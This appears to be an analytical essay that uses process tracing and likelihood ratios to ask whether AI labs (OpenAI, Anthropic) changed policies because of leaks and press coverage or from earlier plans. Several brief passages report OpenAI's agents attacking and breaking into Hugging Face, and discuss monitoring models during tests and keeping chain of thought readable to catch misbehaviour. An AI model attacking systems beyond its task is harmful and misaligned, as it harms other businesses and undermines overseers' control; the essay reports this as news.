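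Vox published its second report, based on leaked documents, on 22 May. One was a letter, signed by OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, telling departing employees that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested equity. Business Insider reported that Altman had signed papers dated 10 April 2023 that set up the holding company for OpenAI's equity and gave the company broad power to take equity back. Vox had also obtained a message in which Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019. In the passage that the blogger Hasnain reproduces, Kwon adds, "The team did catch this ~month ago."

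On 23 May OpenAI said it was removing the ban on criticism from its standard exit paperwork. It also wrote to former employees to release them from the ban, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them. The company said it was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now".

### Which changes did the plan cover?

OpenAI made several changes that week and may have planned only some of them beforehand. The table compares each change with what Altman and Kwon said was already under way.

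| Change | Did OpenAI claim an earlier plan? | When OpenAI promised it |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the threat to vested equity | Yes, for the standard paperwork | By 18 May |
| Removing the ban on criticism from new paperwork | Not clearly | 23 May |
| Releasing people who had already signed | No | 18 May for those who asked, 23 May for nearly everyone |
| Notifying those people | No | 23 May |

Altman's claim concerned the standard exit paperwork, and the only flaw he described was the equity provision, which was also the subject of Kwon's message. A team could have deleted the threat to equity and still asked departing employees never to criticise the company, perhaps in return for severance pay. The claimed plan therefore covers the removal of the equity threat fairly well, but it covers the removal of the ban on criticism only if "fixing" the paperwork included that change too.

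Neither man claimed that OpenAI had already been preparing to release people who had signed. Altman's "too" suggests that he was adding their release to the existing work. He also left it to former employees to contact him, which would have been awkward for people whose agreement forbade them to mention it. Five days later, OpenAI released nearly all of them without waiting for them to ask, and promised to tell them.

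If OpenAI had already planned a general release, Altman would have had good reason to say so on 18 May, when he was trying to calm the same people. The move from help on request to a general release is therefore good evidence that OpenAI was responding to events that week, including the first report, an uproar among its staff and the second report. The dates alone don't separate the effect of the articles from that of the employees, who were themselves reacting to the articles.

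Publicity might still have only sped up the release. Without it, OpenAI could have written new paperwork in June, realised that the old agreements looked bad beside it, and released everyone from them by the end of the year. But nobody at the company has claimed this, and employers often improve contracts for new people without changing the old ones.

The release let former employees criticise OpenAI, but they were still barred from revealing confidential information. In June, current and former staff published an open letter on the right to warn. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggested that their remaining agreements might explain why the letter contained so few specific allegations.

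### Four tests for a document

We can use process tracing to judge whether the lab had already planned the fix. This means checking a causal story against the traces it should have left behind. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished four tests, which differ in how likely a trace would be if the story were true and how likely if it were false.

- A straw-in-the-wind test makes the story slightly more or less likely but cannot decide the matter.
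- In a hoop test, the story must produce the trace to remain believable. Producing it isn't enough to confirm the story.
- A smoking-gun test strongly confirms the story if the trace exists. The story can easily be true without it.
- A doubly decisive test confirms the story if the trace exists and nearly rules it out if it doesn't.

The table below compares tests of the claim that OpenAI had begun removing the equity threat from its new paperwork before it knew about Vox's story. The probabilities are invented to show how the tests differ. The last two columns give the likelihood ratios.

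| Test | Possible trace | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Ratio if found | Ratio if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | An executive tells staff, after the story, that a fix had begun | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | OpenAI's files contain some discussion of the clause from before the story | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Smoking gun | An email from before the story tells lawyers to delete the clause | 0.3 | 0.01 | 30 | 0.71 |
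| Doubly decisive | The full version history contains a draft from before the story without the clause | 0.95 | 0.01 | 95 | 0.05 |

Kwon's message is weak evidence, a "straw in the wind", that the lab had already planned the fix. It is slightly more convincing than a press statement because he was writing to employees, some of whom could have known whether it was true. But the employees were angry and the lab was in the middle of a scandal, so "we had already noticed" was useful to say. A reader who began with even odds would move to 1.5 to 1, or 60%.

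The hoop test requires a search of OpenAI's files, because people who spend a month rewriting a contract will almost certainly mention it in an email or a calendar entry. If a thorough search found nothing, the same reader's confidence would fall from 60% to about 13%. Finding a discussion would support the claim only modestly, because somebody may have noticed the clause in April and decided to leave it alone.

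An email telling a lawyer to delete the clause would be stronger evidence, raising the reader's confidence from 60% to about 98%. Finding no such email would lower that confidence only to about 51%, since a manager could have given the instruction in a meeting.

The version history is the best of the four because it should exist either way. Law departments usually keep successive drafts, and a month of work should have produced at least one without the equity threat. Finding such a draft would raise the reader's confidence from 60% to over 99%, and its absence would lower it to about 7% if the history is complete. The dates also have to come from a source that OpenAI couldn't edit afterwards.

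All four tests depend on when OpenAI first learned about the story, which may have been before 17 May. If Piper had asked for comment on 15 May, a draft from 16 May could be a response to her questions. Kwon's "month ago" would place the discovery of the clause in the second half of April, probably before OpenAI knew about the story, so a draft from April would be far stronger evidence of an existing plan than one from the week of publication.

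### What departing employees received

Outsiders could test the claim without OpenAI's files if people who left between mid-April and mid-May shared their exit paperwork. A revised agreement from early May would come close to proving the claim. An old one would show little, because companies usually keep using the existing form until lawyers approve a new one. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on how to control very capable AI, resigned in the week of Vox's first report. Their paperwork would be useful because of its date, though senior people often negotiate special terms.

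The email that warned an employee about their equity could also help, but Vox dated it only to that spring. If OpenAI sent it in March, it came before the team's claimed discovery and is irrelevant to the plan. If OpenAI sent it in May, the company was still using the threat weeks after supposedly deciding to remove it. That would make Kwon's account harder to believe but wouldn't refute it, since the people handling departures might not have heard about the lawyers' work.

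No dated draft of the new agreement seems to have become public since. OpenAI has had to hand over internal documents in later litigation, including Elon Musk's lawsuit, but that case was about the company's founding promises and structure, so the lawyers had little reason to look for drafts of exit paperwork. OpenAI could have published a draft to prove its account, but companies are reluctant to release legal drafts, and once the scandal had faded it would have gained little by reviving it. If we assume OpenAI would have published proof 20% of the time if it had any, its silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.8, which barely weakens the claim.

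Proof that OpenAI had planned the fix also wouldn't show what prompted it. Kokotajlo left in April, the same month Kwon says the team noticed the clause. If his refusal to sign led someone to read the paperwork properly, then private pressure prompted the plan and was starting to work without publicity. If managers acted because they feared a departing employee would go to the press, then the threat of publicity was partly responsible. The dates are the only evidence that has come out for either possibility.

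Even if OpenAI had started revising the provision, it might not have finished. The provision had been in place for five years, and without the story the revision could have waited behind more urgent legal work. Someone who thinks there was a 60% chance of a real plan, and an 80% chance that OpenAI would have carried out such a plan by the end of 2024, should put the chance of a planned fix by then at 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%.

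### What the signatures prove

The leaked signatures attracted most of the attention in the second week. Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman had known about the terms after all. His signature is some evidence of that, because people are more likely to know what a document says if they signed it. But chief executives sign many papers they haven't read closely, and the incorporation papers were long and technical. Kwon's signature is stronger evidence that he knew, because the letter he signed stated the threat in plain language.

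The signatures are almost no evidence about whether the lab had already planned the fix. Altman signed in April 2023, a year before the claimed discovery of the clause. He would have signed the same papers whether or not the team started a revision in 2024, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.

The leaked documents do have an indirect effect. Altman said in the same message that he hadn't known and that a fix was under way. A reader who stops believing the first claim should put less weight on the second, which is otherwise supported only by Kwon's message. That is a reason to treat the claim about the plan as unproven, but not as disproven, because an executive who lies about what he knew can still be right about what his lawyers were doing.

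The apology for "only changing this language now" is also weak evidence. It could mean that OpenAI acted because of the story, but a company that had been rewriting the contract since April could use the same words, since it would still be five years late. OpenAI apologised for the delay without explaining it. The wording counts slightly against an earlier plan for the wider changes announced that day, because a company with such a plan would probably have mentioned it. But Altman and Kwon had already said that work on the paperwork was under way, and OpenAI might not have wanted to sound defensive by repeating it.

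On this evidence, publicity very probably caused the general release and the notices to former employees. It may also have caused OpenAI to drop the ban on criticism from new paperwork. For people who had not yet left, it may only have hastened the end of the equity threat. As the earlier timing calculation showed, the short delay does not tell us whether publicity caused a change or only hastened it.

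### Why a leak spoils the experiment

Without Vox's story, an observer inside OpenAI could have tested Kwon's account by waiting to see which agreement departing employees received. A new agreement in June would have meant the plan was real, and the old one in December would have meant it probably was not. The story made this test impossible because, from 17 May onwards, everyone at OpenAI who worked on the paperwork knew that the public was watching.

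A leak may show what a lab was doing beforehand, but it also creates publicity that changes what the lab does next. After that, no one can observe whether the lab would have changed by itself. Documents written later can't show this either, because their writers may be responding to the leak or preparing a defence.

Leaked documents are also a selection of what exists. Former employees could give a reporter their own agreements and the emails OpenAI had sent them, but they wouldn't normally have had the legal department's drafts. If there was only a 5% chance of such a draft leaking when it existed, its absence from Vox's documents has a likelihood ratio of 0.95. The leak is therefore very weak evidence about whether OpenAI was preparing to stop, even though it could reveal a great deal about how the company treated people who left.

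Researchers can partly test a lab's claim that it was already working on a subject by looking at the parts of its plans that critics ignored. If the lab carries these out on schedule, this supports the claim. Researchers can also use documents that show what the lab wanted just before the leak, such as Anthropic's leaked draft bill.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico published the draft on 16 October. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that the company first responded by defending the contents as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". The company said they came from a framework it had been promoting since June, and apparently didn't mention any plan to revise the text.

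Within days, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, gave a fuller account, which *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi) reproduces with objections. Cimino described the text as discussion language that the company had shared with a few congressional offices for early feedback. He said Anthropic would update the section on overriding state laws to better match the June framework. By 20 October, the company had told lawmakers that the section's wording was "not precise enough", according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

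The planned-anyway explanation has an initial advantage here, because people circulate discussion drafts in order to revise them, so a later version would almost certainly have been different. It is harder to tell whether Anthropic would have given states more power in that version. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* notes that the company had written in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". This weakly supports Cimino's account, because it shows some earlier sympathy for state power. But the dispute was about how much power states should keep once a strong federal law exists, which the statement doesn't address.

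The draft is better evidence, and it suggests that Anthropic had not already planned the fix. If Anthropic had already decided to let states set standards for evaluators, it is odd that its lobbyists gave lawmakers a text that would stop states from doing so. OpenAI's signatures dated from a year before the claimed plan, but this draft was Anthropic's current proposal when it leaked.

The draft could be consistent with an earlier plan in two ways. The lawyers may have written something broader than the company meant, as "not precise enough" implies. Or Anthropic may have proposed a strong limit on state laws to attract Republican votes, expecting to soften it in negotiation. Cimino said that some members of Congress wouldn't support a bill that left state regulation alone. thezvi replies that circulating a bill tells lawmakers what the company wants, so they may well have taken the text at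 face value. In the second case, Anthropic would have softened the limit only if somebody in Congress had demanded it, so the change would have come from private pressure rather than an earlier plan.

Anthropic's first response defended the text without mentioning a revision, which slightly supports the critics' view that no fix was planned. Suppose a spokesperson would respond this way 50% of the time if Anthropic had planned a revision, and 90% of the time if it hadn't. The response would then be 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely without a plan as with one. The ratio can't be much higher, because press officers often don't know what lawyers are redrafting.

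As with OpenAI, we need to consider the parts separately. On 30 November Dario Amodei published a second essay on pacing AI development, with five principles for legislation. The table compares the essay with the draft and with Cimino's reply.

| Part | Leaked draft | Cimino's reply in October | Amodei's essay in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Overrides some of them | Promises new wording that leaves states a larger role | A federal minimum, with stricter state laws allowed |
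| Evaluators | Register with the Commerce Department, with no licence required | Promises proposals soon | Government agencies or licensed outsiders carry out mandatory tests |
| Blocking a model | Commerce must persuade a federal court that the danger is imminent | Defends a role for courts and offers further discussion | Allows blocking when capabilities pass set limits without matching safeguards |
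| Pace of development | Not covered | Says policies are still being worked out | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build its successors |

The last row is the clearest case of work that had begun before the leak. Amodei had publicly called for a slower pace in September, so the leak can't have given Anthropic the idea, though it might have affected the details or the date. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, had attacked the draft because evaluators could certify themselves, and the November proposal addressed that complaint by requiring them to have a licence. This suggests that the criticism had an effect, though Cimino said in October that the company was already drawing up proposals on evaluators from its own experience with them.

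On state laws, Anthropic went further in November than it had promised in October. The October promise left states a role in particular areas. In November, Amodei asked for federal law to set minimum requirements that states could exceed, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The leak may not explain both steps, because a good deal happened between them.

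Democrats had won control of both houses of Congress from January. The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill introduced in July by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, originally limited state laws too. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new version that would let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Eleven days later Anthropic took a similar position. By then its October compromise would have had trouble passing the new Congress, whatever critics had said about the leak. The October promise is better evidence of the leak's effect because it came before these events and concerned the wording critics had just attacked.

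The criticism seems to have had less effect on the power to block a model. Cimino accepted in October that the standard of proof shouldn't be so high that the government never used the power, but he still wanted courts to guard against abuse. Anthropic has its own reason to want this protection. According to CNA, the American government forced it in June to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI suggested that someone who took safety seriously might still weaken the shutdown power out of distrust of the president. His comment appears in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, which is otherwise hostile to the bill.

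Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a revised bill. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Amodei calling his November proposals "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation", and an outline can leave out the disputed clause. So far the leak has produced a promise and a change of stated position, but not the promised wording.

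This case may still be easier to settle than OpenAI's, because Anthropic sent its text to congressional offices, which should have dated copies and any covering letters and replies. A letter from September that called the language on state laws provisional would support the company's account. If an office had asked for more state power before 16 October and Anthropic had agreed, the change should be credited to private pressure. If the language softened only after the leak, it would be much harder to argue that the company had already planned the change.

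## How far can current and former employees establish the cause?

A lab's staff may know things that leaked drafts don't show, such as who objected to a plan and how managers responded. But an insider who says "we warned them, they refused, and they acted only when the press found out" is making several claims, and may have witnessed only some of the events.

| Claim | Who is likely to know | What would confirm it |
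|---|---|---|
| An employee gave a warning | The employee | A dated copy of the message |
| The lab's leaders received it | The leaders, and the employee if they replied | A reply, or the minutes of a meeting |
| They refused it and gave a reason | Whoever got the answer | The answer in writing |
| They later acted because of publicity | The few people who took part in the later decision | Their messages from before and after the story |

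An employee can often establish everything except whether publicity caused the company to act. Someone who sent a warning knows they sent it and may have kept the reply. But executives may make the later decision in a meeting the employee doesn't attend. An employee who resigned to speak out has also lost access to the company by the time it responds.

### OpenAI's ignored security warnings

On 29 September 2026, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported in The New York Times (*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*) that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to the article, the employees worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time.

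The reporters saw messages containing the warning, so the employees almost certainly gave it. The executives' reply shows that they received it. The reporters may not have read that reply themselves, because the full text, reprinted in DT Next, explicitly attributes only the warning to the messages. The word "ignored" is also slightly wrong, since the executives answered and refused.

Other parts of the story depend on employees who spoke anonymously because they weren't allowed to talk to the press. They said OpenAI added no security measures in response. They could be mistaken, since a company can tighten its security without telling everyone who asked for it. They also said that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months, and that managers dismissed these concerns or acted on them too slowly. If managers acted on some of them, even slowly, then those private warnings had an effect.

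OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for them. In the remarks the newspaper printed, he didn't dispute the emails or the executives' answer. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" and said OpenAI had slowed some development and was strengthening security in research and testing. The newspaper disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. The lawsuit is a reason to read the newspaper's wording carefully, but it gives little reason to doubt that the emails exist.

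The employees' emails are good evidence that a private warning failed, apparently because it threatened a release date. But they were written before the attack, so they can't show why OpenAI changed its practices later. Once its agents had broken into another business, OpenAI had reason to improve its monitoring even if no reporter had noticed. The most useful messages would be those that OpenAI's managers sent when they knew their agents were responsible and the public did not.

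### Did OpenAI act at once on outsiders' reports?

Two accounts in the same article seem to directly contradict each other. Outside security researchers said OpenAI at first disregarded the flaws they reported, while Pusateri said the company acted immediately.

According to *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026), the security firm Hacktron broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts on 25 July. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, told the firm it was "pretty sad" that its researchers had gone to such lengths, but later apologised. OpenAI could have resented Hacktron's report and still repaired the flaw quickly. It fixed the problem within 14 hours of the report, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts*. Hacktron published its account seven weeks after the break-in, so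 publicity didn't cause the repair.

The other case is less favourable to OpenAI. In September the Objective-See Foundation, a security and privacy nonprofit, reported a flaw that could expose a user's private chats. Patrick Wardle, one of its analysts, says the report stalled in OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. It reached the right engineers only after he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who were responsive. Private pressure worked here, but it depended on Wardle's personal contacts.

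Here too, how quickly OpenAI responded depends on when we start counting. Wardle's team could count from the day it submitted the report, and OpenAI from the day the right engineers received it.

A log could settle the dispute if it gave the times of the report, the first reply from a person, any decision to close or reopen the case, the handover to an engineer and the release of the fix. OpenAI should have most of these times, because its published procedure for reported flaws includes an investigation, updates to the researcher and an agreed date for disclosure. If an outside platform also kept a log, researchers would not have to rely on OpenAI's copy. *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026) describes a report about leaked user data that Uzonyi made to OpenAI through the platform Bugcrowd. The report was reopened and validated, and he received $2,000. The reopening suggests an earlier closure, which is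 the kind of entry we would expect if OpenAI had initially disregarded a valid report.

### Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

Former staff are unrepresentative witnesses, because people whose warnings succeeded have less reason to leave. In May 2024, Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had recently left OpenAI. One of them, Jan Leike, said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for "quite some time" before he reached a breaking point. A colleague who won the same disagreements would probably have stayed, so interviews with former staff would miss that success.

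Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic attracted far more attention than most. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear privately. After three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, he was well placed to know what colleagues said to each other. But he objected to the race between the companies and didn't report that managers had refused a particular request. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that he called the safety work inadequate to the pressure on the companies, not fake.

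Coxon's colleagues confirmed part of his account. One wrote in a group chat that The Irish Times quoted, "It's what we've all been saying." This is evidence that the concern was common among staff, but employees can discuss a concern with each other for months without asking a manager to act on it.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon publicly and kept his job. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for keeping superintelligent systems under control. Hubinger's testimony is more convincing because he criticised his own employer and also gave it some credit. The fact that he kept his job doesn't show that junior employees could speak as safely.

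None of this shows whether Coxon's posts caused Dario Amodei to promise, four days later, that outside evaluators could work inside Anthropic. Coxon had left, so he couldn't have watched Amodei decide. He also had a personal reason to think the posts had worked, since he had given up his job. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." If Amodei held these views before the resignation, the posts didn't need to persuade him, but they could still have made the promise easier by showing that his staff would support it.

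People who read drafts of Amodei's 3,800-word essay are best able to establish whether Coxon's posts led to the promise in it. The posts can't have done so if the promise was already in a draft from August, but they become a much more likely cause if someone saw Amodei add it two days after the resignation. Few people would have seen the drafts, and most of them probably work for Anthropic or advise it.

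### Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers?

People can also describe OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in detail without knowing its cause. All three had pressed the company to keep its models' chain of thought readable. The chain of thought is the working text a model writes before it answers, and researchers can check it for signs of misbehaviour.

According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Balesni posted a proposal on the subject by Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety research group Redwood Research, in an internal channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Balesni says he also discussed a similar proposal with a board member and a senior executive. If so, leaders almost certainly received the concern. It is less clear that they refused it, because OpenAI's research leaders have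 said they agree that keeping models readable requires an industry-wide commitment.

On 1 September, the news site The Information published a story about the design of Astra, then OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security team asked the three researchers, among others, to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages to talk to Greenblatt. About a week later, on 1 October, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

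Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* compares the reasons they say they heard.

| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their response |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared company secrets |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her the access, and she reported opening a sensitive message by mistake |

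OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers violated clear policies on sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces a statement in which the company added that the breach went beyond what their public letter described, and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. According to KJZZ, OpenAI told NPR that each of them had broken policies more than once. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of the messaging app Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself. OpenAI did not say publicly what the larger breach was.

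The researchers are the best available sources on what OpenAI told them, though Korbak says nobody put the reason in writing. Their evidence about OpenAI's motive is weaker, because Korbak wrote only that he "believed" his warnings about monitoring were the cause, and Balesni also presented his explanation as a belief.

Wiblin thinks the reasons OpenAI gave for dismissing the three employees were probably pretexts, because they were weak and differed from person to person even though the dismissals came at the same hour. But the differences are only modest evidence of retaliation, because an investigation that began with a leak could easily have found a different breach in each person's messages or accounts.

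OpenAI's denial that it retaliated is weak evidence too. Understanding AI points out that a company that had retaliated would have strong incentives not to admit it. OpenAI's support for the recommendations in the researchers' letter is also weak evidence. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi argues that OpenAI would have expressed support whether or not it meant it.

OpenAI may have withheld details to hide a poor reason or to respect its former employees' privacy. thezvi suggests that an earlier case may also have made it cautious. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024, says the company told him exactly which action led to his dismissal, and thezvi thinks this made OpenAI look worse.

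OpenAI may also have had mixed motives, finding real breaches but judging them more harshly because the three were troublesome. We could test this by looking at the other employees whom the security team questioned. If some who hadn't campaigned on safety had broken the same rules and kept their jobs, retaliation would become more likely. If OpenAI dismissed people for similar breaches whatever their opinions, its account would become more convincing.

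The researchers and Greenblatt deny leaking secrets, but the disappearing messages that might have supported their denial no longer exist. Korbak says such messages are basic security practice in Silicon Valley. He also talked to Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack, so the company should still have that part of the conversation.

thezvi noted that people still at OpenAI had not commented. Frightened employees would keep quiet, but so would employees who accepted the company's explanation and didn't want to discuss former colleagues. Their silence does little to settle why OpenAI dismissed the three. If employees have become more afraid, however, reporters will hear even less about private warnings that succeed and will rely more on people who have left.

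### Executives as witnesses

Executives are often the only people who can say directly why a lab changed course, but they have an interest in the answer. "We heard the feedback" and "already planned" can both be true, as with Meta's image feature and OpenAI's exit paperwork, but each flatters the lab. Claiming a fix was already planned may also discourage the next campaign, because critics can't easily say the lab gave in to pressure.

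OpenAI made another such claim in its statement about the dismissals, saying it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside safety assessors. The three researchers had urged it to keep its promise on this, and the statement implied that it needed no urging. The researchers were no longer there to check, but the assessors know when negotiations began and whether the terms improved after the letter appeared. They might need OpenAI's permission to reveal this. METR declined to comment on the dismissals, and said OpenAI had redacted some of what it could share about a trial in which outside researchers assessed the company's safety systems from within.

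OpenAI also released part of an internal memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. The company said staff received the memo on 7 October, the day before the three researchers posted the letter. If so, the posts can't have prompted the memo. But the dismissals had been in the news for almost a week, so the research leader may already have been writing with outsiders in mind.

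Labs sometimes credit their own staff for a decision. On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release its model GPT-6.1 Astra because of security concerns its researchers had raised. If that explanation is complete, private pressure had a major success. But crediting the researchers also made OpenAI look like a company that listens to its staff, at a time when it badly needed to look that way. The researchers could confirm that they raised the concerns and that executives accepted them, but they probably couldn't say whether the executives would have done so in a year without a scandal.

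An executive's explanation is more convincing when it makes the executive look bad. If a chief executive told colleagues in private, "We are only doing this because of the article," that would be strong evidence, because the executive would be admitting that the lab had been unwilling to act on the merits. The remark would be weaker evidence if the executive were trying to persuade reluctant colleagues, since blaming the press can be an easy way to end an argument.

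### Anonymous interviews, emails and sworn testimony

Anonymity lets current staff talk without losing their jobs, but readers can't tell whether the source attended the relevant meeting or has a grudge. A second anonymous source helps only if they learned the facts independently. Suppose an employee says that a story caused a change, and that the employee would be three times as likely to say this if it were true than if it were false. A reader who began with even odds should now be 75% confident. A second employee who watched the decision and independently reached the same view would raise this to 90%. If the second employee had only heard it from the first, the reader should stay at 75%.

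A signed statement is easier to challenge than an anonymous one. The three researchers wrote in their letter that they had dealt with outside groups "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", according to Engadget. Those board members and executives know whether this is true and could contradict it. Signing a false claim could damage the researchers' careers or lead to a lawsuit. But people who sign a statement may leave out facts that their confidentiality agreements cover.

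Hindsight can't have affected the emails in which the two employees warned OpenAI about monitoring, because the employees didn't yet know that its agents would attack Hugging Face. But a reporter's source can choose which emails to hand over, and a complete set might include a later message in which an executive agreed to some of the requests.

A court can order people to hand over documents and punish them for lying. In the spring of 2026, a jury heard Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a commercial company. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified by video that Sam Altman had once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. She answered "no" when asked whether he had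 been telling the truth.

If Murati is right, an employee who repeated Altman's explanation to a reporter would have been honest but mistaken. Similarly, the two employees who warned about monitoring may have reported the executives' answer accurately without knowing whether the release date was the real reason for it.

The trial also produced a private record that bears on motive. OpenAI argued that it had to become commercial to pay for its research. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the change was faithful to its original mission (Gulf News, *OpenAI co-founder under fire in Musk trial over $30 billion stake*, 2026). But days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, Brockman had written in his journal, "What will take me to $1B?" The journal featured prominently in court (Atkins, *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*, 2026).

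Brockman's journal is better evidence of his thinking at the time than his testimony years later, when he held a stake worth $30 billion. He wrote the journal for himself, before the lawsuit. It still doesn't prove that money caused the decision, because he could have wanted both money and more research, and other people took part in it.

Some senators have called for investigations into AI, and at a hearing they could ask lab executives similar questions under oath. The most useful questions would be what the executives had decided before a story appeared, who knew about the decision and where they recorded it, because other witnesses and documents could contradict a false answer. If a senator asked what the lab would have done without the story, an executive could only guess, and although an oath discourages lying, it wouldn't make the guess more accurate.

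## Can credit be divided when several pressures act at once?

An executive might honestly give several reasons for one decision, such as a lawsuit, a worried director and a newspaper story. It is hard to work out how much each one mattered, because the answer depends on how the pressures combine.

### Two small cases

Suppose an employee sends managers a memo about a problem, a newspaper runs a story about it, and the lab fixes it. Suppose also that credit means the difference something made, given everything else that happened. If either the memo or the story would have been enough alone, neither gets any credit, because the lab would have made the fix without it. If the lab would have ignored either one alone, each gets full credit, because removing it would have prevented the fix.

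| | Either was enough | Both were needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lab's response to one alone | Fixes the problem | Does nothing |
| Lab's response to both | Fixes the problem | Fixes the problem |
| Credit for each, judged by removing it | 0 | 1 |
| Credit for each, split equally | ½ | ½ |

The credits in the third row add up to 0 in one case and 2 in the other, although the lab made one fix each time. People who want shares that add up to 1 can use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Under this rule, each pressure gets credit for whatever changes when it arrives, averaged over every order in which the pressures could arrive one at a time. The first to arrive produces the fix if either pressure is enough alone, and the second does if both are needed. The memo and the story each come first in half of the orders, so each gets one half in both cases.

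The equal split is fair, but it doesn't help an employee decide whether to call a reporter when the memo is already on a manager's desk. If the memo is enough, the call achieves nothing and the employee may lose their job over it. If the lab will act only under both pressures, the fix depends on the call. The equal split also doesn't show whether publicity was necessary, which it was for the second fix but not the first.

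Giving the memo and the story zero credit each doesn't mean that pressure was useless, since the lab would have done nothing if both had been absent. A manager's testimony won't always reveal a redundant cause either. A manager could be right to say "We did it because of the memo" even if the lab would have given way to the newspaper a week later.

### OpenAI keeps its nonprofit in control

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and since 2019 has run its business through a company the nonprofit controls. In December 2024 it announced a plan to turn that company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that may weigh a social mission against its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would have held shares in the company but no longer controlled it. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

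Several groups had been pressing OpenAI. On 9 April, nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Later that month a second letter went to Bonta and to Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated. ProMarket (2025) lists former OpenAI employees, civic leaders and academics among the signatories, who warned that the plan threatened to violate OpenAI's founding purpose. Three Nobel laureates also signed the second letter. Wiblin thinks more than 10 million people saw his summary on social media.

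Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and owns a competitor, was suing to stop the conversion, and some former employees had filed a brief on his side. In March the judge refused to block the plan immediately, but according to 80,000 Hours' *Judge plants a legal time bomb under OpenAI*, her order left open several ways to challenge the plan.

The two attorneys general were meanwhile talking to OpenAI in private, and they had a threat of their own. Jennings could have gone to court, because under Delaware law the state's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

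OpenAI (2025) said it made the decision "after hearing from civic leaders" and after constructive dialogue with the offices of both attorneys general. It mentioned neither Musk nor the open letters. That omission is weak evidence that they had no influence, because few companies would credit a rival who was suing them. "Civic leaders" could mean the people who signed the petitions or advisers OpenAI had invited to meetings. OpenAI also had a reason to flatter the attorneys general, since it still needed them not to oppose the new plan.

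The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) similarly attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Elected officials also benefit from claiming credit, but the two officials' legal power makes this claim believable.

### Did publicity produce the private pressure?

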